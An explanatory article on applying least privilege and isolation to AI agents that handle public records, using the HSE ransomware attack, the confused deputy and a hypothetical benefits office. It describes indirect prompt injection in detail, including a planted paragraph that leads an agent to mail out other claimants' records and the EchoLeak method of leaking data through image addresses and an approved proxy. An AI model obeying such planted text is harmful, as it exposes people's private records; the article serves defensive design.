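# Least privilege and isolation for AI agents that handle sensitive public records

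## How a breach spreads, and what an AI agent changes

Least privilege and isolation are old principles of computer security. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. Isolation means separating systems so that someone who controls one cannot use it to reach the others. Both principles limit what intruders can get once inside, though neither keeps them out. That limit matters a great deal in a hospital network or a tax authority, where one set of systems may hold personal records on much of the population.

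Public services are now connecting AI agents to their records. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it look things up and take actions over several steps. Least privilege and isolation apply to agents too, but they were designed for ordinary programs, whose code determines in advance how they use a permission. How an agent uses a permission depends partly on the text it is reading.

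### One letter through a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office holds records on 2,000,000 claimants. Its agent reads 3,000 letters and emails in a ten-hour day, or one every twelve seconds. For each one, it looks up the sender's record and drafts a reply, which it can also send.

Suppose a claimant writes to ask why her housing payment fell in March. The office's software gives the model a single block of text containing the office's standing instructions followed by her letter. The model can't query the database directly, so it writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names an outside function and fills in the details. Here it asks for the record with her claimant number. Ordinary software runs the query under the agent's own account and adds the result to the model's text. The record shows that her reported earnings rose in February. The model writes a reply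 explaining this and makes a second tool call to email it to her.

The database checks only whether the agent's account may read the record and has no information about why the agent asked for it. The instructions, the letter and the record all reach the model as text.

When the office first installs the agent, its lookup function accepts any claimant number, because any claimant might write in, and its send function accepts any address. An agent's reach is all the records it could read and all the actions it could take with its permissions (security writers call the damage that could result the "blast radius"). This agent's reach is 2,000,000 records and an outgoing mailbox, although it needs only about 3,000 of those records for a day's work.

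### From one computer to a health service

An intruder's first foothold often gives little access. Someone who tricks a clerk into opening an infected attachment controls one desktop computer and can see what that clerk can see. To reach another machine, the intruder needs a route, meaning a connection that the network will carry, and authority, meaning an account that the other machine accepts. Such accounts are often easy to find. If an administrator once logged in to the clerk's computer to fix something, the login details may still be in its memory, and they may work on hundreds of other machines. The intruder logs in to one of those, looks for more accounts, and repeats the process.

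Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do with a stolen account. A clerk's account opens that clerk's files and little else, and an administrator's account for one department's servers does not work on another department's. If the networks are also separated, an intruder with a valid password still cannot connect to systems on the other side. An organisation needs both safeguards because staff have to cross some network boundaries to do their jobs, and a flaw in a program can sometimes let an intruder in without a valid account.

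In 2021, neither was adequate at Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services. The fullest account of what followed is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned. PwC relied on the incident's investigators for its technical findings and did not repeat their forensic work.

On 16 March 2021 an HSE employee received an email with a malicious Excel file attached, and opened the file two days later. On 31 March the antivirus software on that workstation detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but it was set only to monitor, so it blocked nothing. The investigators found no significant activity between 1 April and 6 May. On 7 May the intruder used highly privileged accounts for the first time and took over HSE servers. Between 8 and 12 May the intruder also broke into systems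 in seven hospitals. Over the next day or so the intruder browsed folders, opened files and packed some of them into archives. At about one in the morning on 14 May the intruder ran the Conti ransomware at the HSE and in six of the seven hospitals, encrypting files so that their owners could not use them.

The intruder had a foothold for roughly seven weeks before doing much with it, then spread through a national health service in just one more week.

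Estimates of how far the attack spread differ. HSE managers told PwC that it had encrypted 80% of the IT environment. The investigators found signs of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations, and those workstations were only about a twentieth of the HSE's roughly 70,000 end-user devices. The investigators' count is the safer figure to use, though it is a lower bound because staff had rebuilt or restored some machines before anyone could examine them. They also found that the intruder had directly compromised 180 systems. Control of those systems and of administrators' accounts was apparently enough to encrypt at least 6,300 machines.

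PwC traced the scale of the attack to the network's design and permissions. The national health network was largely "flat", with few internal barriers. The HSE had kept it that way to give staff easy access to the applications they needed, but the design also gave an intruder what the review calls "freedom to roam". Many of the network's separate login systems, known as domains, also had two-way trust relationships with one another. Such a trust lets authenticated users in one domain use resources and systems in the other, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General. In effect, many legally separate hospitals sat inside one security boundary, and the HSE had no power to impose security standards on all of them. Administrators held a "complex and unmapped" set of access rights across the network.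 A presentation to the HSE's board six months earlier had listed excessive account privileges among the known weaknesses.

PwC also found high-risk gaps in 25 of the 28 controls it considers most effective against this kind of attack, so those two things were not solely to blame. Nobody can say how far the ransomware would have got on a better-divided network with everything else unchanged. But two details in the review do show separate parts of the defence at work.

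One comes from a hospital that the review calls only Hospital A. The intruder failed many times to log in, then probably exploited a known flaw that the hospital had not yet patched. Lacking a working password held the intruder back only briefly, because the open network allowed repeated attempts to find other ways in. The hospital noticed, called in outside help, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. These steps took away both the intruder's authority and routes, and together with the hospital's existing security software they kept the ransomware from running there.

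The other is the COVID-19 vaccination system, which the HSE had deliberately hosted in the cloud, apart from its main IT environment. It was offline for only a few hours, because the separation spared it from the shutdown that followed everywhere else. This is weaker evidence that separation keeps intruders out, since nothing in the review suggests that the intruder tried to get into the vaccination system and failed. Shortly after five in the morning on 14 May, staff decided to cut all of the national network's internal and external connections, and the HSE went on to switch off all its systems. This was also isolation, but it was applied late and to everything at once. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services, and recovery took more than four months, even though the attackers released a decryption key after six days.

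### Permissions, checks and refusals

The remedies for most of this were decades old by then. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers and commissioned a panel to work out how. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported the panel's view that if a malicious user gained control of one node of a network, "the entire network may be compromised". In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson added that exchanges between linked computers appear safe, which masks the danger of linking them. Half a century later, the HSE wrongly concluded from Hospital A's warning that the hospital was attacking the HSE.

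Security engineers still cite the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), published three years after Anderson's study. The paper covers computers that many people use at once, and its examples include medical information systems and government social service systems. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight principles, three of which matter most here.

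Least privilege, the best known of these principles, means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege, because few programs hold it. The HSE had not mapped its administrator rights, so it had lost this second benefit too.

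Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery. A system that stores the result of a check to save time must update it whenever someone's rights change. Saltzer and Schroeder note that this requires "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". On a 1975 time-sharing machine, that meant knowing which user had logged in, but it is the hard part of applying complete mediation to an agent.

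The remaining one, fail-safe defaults, means refusing access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to add someone to a list of permitted users, that person complains and the administrator fixes it the same day. If the system admits everyone except those on a list of forbidden users, a missing entry lets the wrong person in and nobody complains. At the benefits office, a mail function that refuses any address it does not recognise will annoy some claimants in its first week, but one that blocks only known bad addresses will seem to work until it sends records to a bad address that is not on its list.

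In the same paper's glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as separation into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible". Hardly any public service can work like that. The benefits agent, for example, has to receive letters and send replies. In practice, isolation means choosing which few flows to leave open.

Something has to carry out the checking, and Anderson's study had already described what it should look like. A reference monitor stands between every program and everything that program might read, change or run, and compares each attempt with a list of what the user behind the program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

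- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it, for every program without exception.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

Anderson tested a Honeywell machine of the day against these demanding requirements, and it failed. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but this check was not always in force, because most of the operating system ran with it suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

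An instruction to a language model, such as "only open the record of the person who wrote the letter", meets none of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Other text the model reads can undermine the instruction, nothing guarantees that the model will apply it to every tool call, and nobody can yet examine a large model completely enough to certify what it will do. The instruction may well improve the agent's everyday behaviour, but the check has to run in ordinary software outside the model.

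Smith (2012) found in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege had become a staple of information security, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for anyone deploying an agent, because organisations are used to deciding what an account may do but much less used to checking every use of it.

### The confused deputy

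Even a carefully enforced list of permissions misses one kind of failure. The standard description of it is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a two-page story by the programmer Norm Hardy. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, and Hardy calls the story "nearly true".

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

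One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. When the compiler asked to open the file, the operating system checked the compiler's rights and let it overwrite the billing information.

The mistake is surprisingly hard to identify. The compiler could not refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that it became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission, and that foreseeing this would have required examining every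 situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy argues that the compiler was running with both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to keep them apart. It needed its own authority to write the statistics file, but it should have used the customer's to write the debugging output, and then the attempt to write to the billing file would have failed. Security people now use the term "confused deputy" for a program with high permissions that someone tricks into using them on behalf of a person who has fewer.

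Tymshare first patched the system by letting the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. That worked until some applications needed more than two. Hardy favours using capabilities instead. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that is itself proof that its holder may use the object it names. In a system built this way, instead of typing a file name, the customer gives the compiler a ticket that both identifies the output file and carries the right to write to it. A customer with no ticket for the billing file therefore cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

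### Correct permissions, someone else's purpose

The benefits agent can be misused in the same way as the compiler. A letter might begin as an ordinary enquiry but include a paragraph, worded like an instruction from the office, that asks for four other claimants' records to be sent to a given email address. If the model follows that paragraph (an attack known as prompt injection), it makes four lookups and sends one email. The database allows the lookups because the agent has permission to read any claimant's record, and the mail system allows the email because the agent has permission to send it. The sender of the letter, who has no access to either system, gets the records through the agent's access without stealing a password. An auditor who compared the agent's permissions with its job description might find nothing to correct.

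This is a harder form of Hardy's problem. The compiler wrote files at a limited number of places in its code, and it was clear at each one whether the output was for Tymshare or for the customer. A patient programmer could have found them all and marked each with the right authority. The agent has no such places, because the same model produces both the lookup needed to answer the claimant's question and the one the planted paragraph calls for, and the two requests look identical when they reach the database. The Tymshare customer also had only one field to abuse, the file name, while an attacker might use any sentence in a letter.

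Saltzer and Schroeder's condition that the source of every request must be known also fails here. The source of a tool call is formally the agent's account, which a system can verify. But the office needs to know whether the request stems from its own instructions or from something a stranger wrote, and the account name does not show this.

The attack is also much shorter than the one on the HSE. The HSE intruder had to get onto a workstation, acquire administrators' accounts and work through the network from one hospital to the next, using tools that antivirus software could recognise and in some cases did. The benefits agent already has access to the records and permission to read them, because it needs them to answer letters. An outsider who can steer it does not have to move through the network or install anything, and the logs record an authorised account making its usual kind of tool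 call.

Permissions and network boundaries still limit what can go wrong. If the agent's account can only open claimant records, a paragraph planted in a letter cannot make it change a bank account number, and if its network is separate from payroll's, it cannot reach payroll. But even if the office has set every permission correctly, a letter can still determine how the agent uses those permissions.

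## How text planted in a letter or email takes over an agent's permissions

The paragraph planted in the letter to the benefits office is an indirect prompt injection. It is "indirect" because the attacker hides the instructions in material the agent reads while working, instead of typing them to the model.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem before, called SQL injection. Suppose the benefits office has an older web page where claimants type their surname to check an appointment. The program behind the page builds a command in SQL, the language that most databases accept, by pasting the surname into it. Someone could type a surname, then the punctuation that marks the end of a name, then a command of their own, and the database would run that command as well. Attacks like this have let outsiders copy or change entire databases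 through a text box on a web page.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, which fixes what the command will do. It then sends the surname separately, and the database can only compare it with the surnames it holds. If someone types a command into the surname box, the database searches for a person with that name and finds nobody, so the defence works without anything having to recognise the attack.

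In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that prompt injection probably can't be fixed the way SQL injection can, although many people who secure websites assume it can. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the essay in December 2025.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. The office's standing instructions, the claimant's letter and the database record go in as one sequence, and the model applies the same arithmetic to all of it. Nothing fixes what the model will do before the letter arrives, and the letter affects whatever the model produces afterward.

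Developers can put markers around the letter's text, or train the model to favour the office's instructions over anything elsewhere that looks like an instruction. Both measures help, but a trained model may still follow an instruction inside the markers, whereas a database cannot run a query parameter as a command.

The office should still use parameterised queries for the agent's own lookups, because they stop the database from running SQL contained in a letter. But the planted paragraph can get the agent to look up a stranger's record without any SQL, because that lookup is a well-formed query with an ordinary claimant number as its parameter.

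Perfectly separating data from instructions wouldn't suit the job anyway. A surname in a search box is only data, but a claimant who writes that she has moved and would like her letters sent to her sister's house is supplying data and making a request in the same sentence. An agent that ignored every request in its mail would be useless, because the office wants it to act on the requests that the sender is entitled to make. That entitlement depends on who the sender is and what that person may do, which markers around the letter can't establish.

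David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that a language model, unlike an ordinary confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler, cannot be fixed, so designers can make attacks rarer and less damaging but cannot remove the risk. They should work out the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools, and then limit those tools with ordinary software. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

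This argument gives good reason to think that nothing in a model's design rules the attack out, but it does not show how often attacks on a well-trained model succeed.

### How outsiders' text gets in

The inbox is the obvious way into a public service's agent, but there are others:

- Letters and emails. When software converts a scanned letter to text, it can pick up print too small or faint for a clerk to notice.
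- Web forms, above all the free-text boxes at the end.
- Attachments such as payslips, tenancy agreements and medical certificates, which can carry comments and hidden text as well as the visible page.
- Referral notes from doctors, charities and other agencies. The office may trust the sender, but the note may repeat what a client wrote.
- Web pages that the agent opens, for example to check an employer's details.
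- Tool descriptions. The model gets a written description of each outside function it can call. If a supplier provides the function, the supplier usually writes that text too.
- Stored memory, meaning notes that an agent keeps from one task for use in later ones. A planted sentence that reaches the notes in March may affect another claimant's case in June.

The office's own database can also contain text from outsiders. If a clerk pastes part of a letter into the notes field of a claimant's record, the agent will later read the letter writer's words in what looks like an internal document. To judge whether a text is safe, the office therefore has to know who could have written it, not just which system it came from.

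### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, leak an organisation's internal data. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee is allowed to open and adds what it finds to the text given to the model. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from Aim's disclosure.

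The attacker sent an employee an email with no attachment or malware. It was worded like an ordinary business request to a person, and Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier did not flag it. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so that nothing in Copilot's answer would point back to it.

The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot about something sensitive. Copilot's search then retrieved the attacker's email along with the internal documents. The model followed the instructions planted in the email and picked out the most sensitive details in its context.

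Copilot couldn't send email, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. A web address can carry data because whatever follows the site's name goes to that site with the request. The planted instructions made Copilot include in its answer a picture whose address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the stolen details. Programs that display such answers fetch pictures automatically, so they could send the data to the attacker as soon as the answer appeared. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a file or follow a link.

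The attack also got past two more safeguards. Copilot's output filter removed links to outside sites only if they were written in the usual way, and the attack used a less common notation that puts the address at the foot of the text. The browser loaded pictures only from sites on an approved list, but that list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the researchers sent the data out through it.

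The classifier and the link filter both worked by recognising bad content, and each missed a variant. The approved list was closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default, but it failed because one approved destination would forward requests to any other destination. Any restriction on outbound traffic can have this weakness.

Copilot opened only what the employee could have opened. Reddy and Gujral still class the attack as a violation of least privilege, because Copilot brought in a stranger's email along with internal documents. That seems right, since a question about an internal project rarely needs an answer from an unknown outsider.

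Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published the details on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes images and the less common kind of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot in some settings. These changes blocked the route by which data got out and left fewer ways for planted text to get in, but the model still has no boundary between instructions and data.

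Microsoft reported no known cases of EchoLeak being used against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in everyday use, but only the researchers who found it are known to have carried it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

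*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link, though the victim still had to click it. In 2025 researchers also reported ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the theft might not appear in the logs of the user's own browser or organisation, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. A public body that rents its agent as an online service could miss a theft in the same way.

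The benefits agent can send email to any address, so it would be an easier target than Copilot. An attacker wouldn't need a picture, an unusual link or a Teams service to get data out.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

EchoLeak got past one company's safeguards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences and broke nearly all of them most of the time. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

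Developers often test a defence by replaying a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. The procedure is a loop: write a candidate text, run it against the defended model, score the result, revise the text and try again. They revised texts in four ways:

- calculating from the model's internal numbers which changes would help;
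- training a second model to write attacks, with a reward for success;
- breeding variants of the best texts so far, with a language model supplying the mutations;
- running an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

They chose whichever method looked most promising for each defence. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model.

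| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known attacks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on example attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Every case tested |
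| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

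MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with summarising the material as its only task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the material must have prompted the call, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers who knew this evaded the alarm by writing texts that took effect only in the first run.

The detectors also had a weakness, because many of the successful texts contained nothing openly hostile and read like routine office procedure. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of innocent mail.

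Automated search succeeded in 69% of a set of cases that people also attempted, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Unlike someone writing to a benefits office, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a detector, could see its confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues allowed this because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort that would take. They also warn against ranking the defences by these figures, since the tests differed. So an office can't use the table to estimate what share of hostile letters would work on its agent.

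A good score on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defense works. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection but 96% of those adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as an easy way to stop careless attackers, as long as nobody relies on them alone.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

An attacker whose first letter fails can send another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most resistant models of late 2025. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. Rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%.

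If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independent of all the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 4.7%, this gives predictions of 38% for ten attempts, which is a little high, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose about 7.5% of attempts succeed in 63% of the test scenarios, and none succeed in the other 37%. A single attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, at least one of ten attempts succeeds in 34% of scenarios, and at least one of a hundred succeeds in 63%. These figures almost exactly match Gray Swan's measurements. Other mixtures would fit too, and real scenarios probably don't divide so neatly. But any variation of this kind makes the success rate over repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts, because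 further attempts add nothing once an easy target has been breached and add little against a hard one.

An office can't tell from the average whether its own agent is an easy or a hard target. In this imagined mixture, at least one of a hundred letters will almost certainly succeed against an easy target, but all hundred may fail against a hard one.

Published attack success rates are also calculated differently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per scenario and reported that 8.0% of all attempts succeeded, or 1.4% with improved safeguards. Gray Swan's 63.0% is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's figures.

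An attack's chance of success also depends on where the agent is working. According to VentureBeat, test results published in February 2026 show that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker who made 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once. Added safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure to 57.1%.

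### The models of late 2026

Resistance has improved greatly since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attacks came from public competitions, and Gray Swan picked ones that worked on several models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after fifteen attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved graphical interfaces. The rate after fifteen attempts was 0.0% in the scenarios where the model called tools, which are the closest to the benefits agent's work.

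OpenAI's models also score well on the company's own tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the company's October figure for that model, which implies that roughly 3% of indirect attacks succeeded. The figure can't be compared with Anthropic's results without the number of attempts and the kind of attacker.

The Gray Swan attacks were all fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give false comfort. It therefore also commissioned adaptive tests from Gray Swan, whose automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic also ran a browser test with ten attempts at each scenario. The added safeguards in the table are probes that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

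| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface, adaptive attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
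| Web browser, attacks written against an older model | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters but fully protected only two of 38 scenarios. A filter that stops most attempts offers little protection against an attacker who can make 200. Anthropic reasonably calls this test highly permissive, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers seldom know their target that well, and 200 failed attempts might get them noticed.

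The high coding rates arose because Anthropic's safety classifiers pass some requests, such as those that resemble hacking, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, they passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is impressive, but the classifiers did not choose requests at random, so the two models received different kinds of requests. The hand-overs also mean that the model named in an office's contract may not be the one reading the letter. They were much rarer outside coding, at under 10% of runs in the tool-use part of the fixed benchmark.

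None of the adaptive tests in the system card involves an agent that answers letters and looks up records through tools. The 0.0% for tool use comes only from fixed attacks.

### How much to rely on a resistant model

Some people now think better training has made the problem tolerable, and recent results support them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker built to find weaknesses so that they can be trained out before release, and says OpenAI's latest models already score near the maximum on the common tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. That may well be good enough for someone who uses an agent to summarise a personal inbox.

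But Opus 5's later results are less reassuring, and they show that a model's measured resistance depends on which attackers it has faced. In Anthropic's September tests, the stronger coding attacker broke it in all 40 scenarios, with 90.93% of attempts succeeding when the added safeguards were off. A model can be strong against attacks in coding and weak against them in browsing, or the reverse. The attack success rate against Opus 5 on the fixed Gray Swan benchmark also rose, from the 2.0% after fifteen attempts that The Decoder reported to 4.8% in September. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the comparison and changed how the test handled flagged requests.

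Others hold that designers must assume an attacker can take over the model. In August, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." OpenAI conceded that December that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. More recently, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has an interest in finding such attacks, but the claim is consistent with Anthropic's own results from adaptive attacks.

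Even a low attack success rate may not be enough to protect the benefits office. Fable 5.1's 0.1% on the fixed benchmark is rounded from five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If each hostile letter independently had that five-in-7,124 chance, a thousand letters would give the attacker about even odds of at least one success. An attacker sending ten a day would need a hundred working days, and the hostile letters would make up one in 300 of the letters and emails the office receives. The true odds could be much lower, since the formula overstated the risk for Opus 4.5, or higher, because an attacker can learn from the agent's replies. The office has no good way to find out which, and with the permissions it first gave the agent, one success could expose any of 2,000,000 records.

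A model's resistance to planted instructions is a good reason to choose it over another model, since it will prevent many incidents, but it doesn't justify giving the agent wider permissions. The office should base permissions on what would happen if an attack succeeded, because it can work that out from its own systems and the answer doesn't change when someone invents a better attack.

David C relays a rule: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person has. A claimant may see only her own record. If the agent could open only that record while handling her letter, the database would block the four lookups in the planted paragraph, even if the paragraph had completely taken over the model. The rule depends on knowing who wrote the letter, and anyone can sign a claimant's name. The office would therefore also have to send replies only to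 the address it already holds for her, so that any reply to an impostor's letter would go to the claimant.

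## Deciding what the agent may touch and how much could be lost

To set sensible limits on its agent, the benefits office first needs to know what the agent can reach now and how much damage a successful attack would do.

### Listing what the agent can reach

Someone at the office lists every source the agent reads, every tool it can call and every way information can leave. For each entry, they note whether an outsider could have written any of the text. They then follow David C's advice and ask what an attacker could do by using it directly.

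| What the agent can touch | Outsiders' text? | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming letters and emails | Yes, all of it | Read other people's letters in the queue |
| Record lookup | Yes, in the notes field | Read any of 2,000,000 records |
| Email sending | Yes, when the agent quotes a letter | Send anything to anyone from a government address |
| Notes kept between tasks | Yes, when the agent copies from a letter | Plant instructions that affect later cases |
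| The screen where clerks see drafts | Yes, when a draft quotes a letter | Send data out through a picture that loads by itself |

EchoLeak got data out of Copilot through the screen, which is easy to leave off the list because people don't usually think of it as a tool. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the possible ways out "almost limitless" and includes links that a user has to click. If the office later lets the agent open employers' websites, the list will gain a tool that both brings in outsiders' text and lets data out.

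The list should also name functions instead of products. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for AI agents, through which an agent could read problem reports that strangers had filed on public projects, read private code, and propose changes in a way that revealed that code. A single entry for "GitHub" would have hidden the danger of combining these functions.

Organisations often know which systems an account can log in to but have only a vague idea of what it can do there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential may give an agent access without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

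### Two tests for a dangerous combination

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a quick way to find the worst problem on such a list. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

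The attacker needs the untrusted content to deliver the instruction, the private data to steal, and the external channel to receive it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown this kind of theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the external channel, which is decent evidence that removing one of the three elements works. But they fixed each flaw only after someone had found it, and an office that connects its own tools has no vendor watching the combination.

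Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test. Meta widens the third element to cover changing state as well as communicating externally. Changing state means altering anything that lasts outside the conversation, such as a record, a payment or a setting. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of the following within one session:

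- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts without the earlier text in the model's context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to validate them.

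The benefits agent fails both tests because it reads strangers' letters, opens claimants' records and sends email in the same session without anyone checking.

### What it costs to remove one element

Meta's example is an email assistant that faces much the same attack as the benefits agent. Its developer can restrict it to mail from trustworthy senders, keep it away from private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The benefits office could do any of these, but it would give up more than someone with a personal inbox would.

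To keep outsiders' text away from the agent, clerks would have to read the letters and give the agent only a claimant number and a topic chosen from a menu. If reading a letter takes a clerk two minutes, 3,000 letters a day take 100 hours of staff time, and the agent loses most of its purpose. Accepting letters only from trusted senders makes little sense for an office that has to answer 2,000,000 people. The notes field would still contain text from outsiders.

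Without access to records, the agent could sort the mail and answer general questions, but it couldn't properly answer the many letters that depend on details of a person's case. It could tell the claimant who asked why her housing payment fell in March how earnings affect payments, but not that her reported earnings rose in February.

The office could instead stop the agent from sending email and have clerks check and send its drafts. At a minute per draft, this would take 50 hours a day, half the time needed to read the letters. The check also works only if the clerks pay attention, and Meta notes that its rule can fail when users blindly confirm a warning.

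Letting the agent send only to addresses the office already holds takes less work, but it wouldn't stop a claimant from getting four other people's records sent to her own approved address. To prevent that, the office would also have to apply the rule that David C relays, with permissions that let the agent open only her record while it handles her letter.

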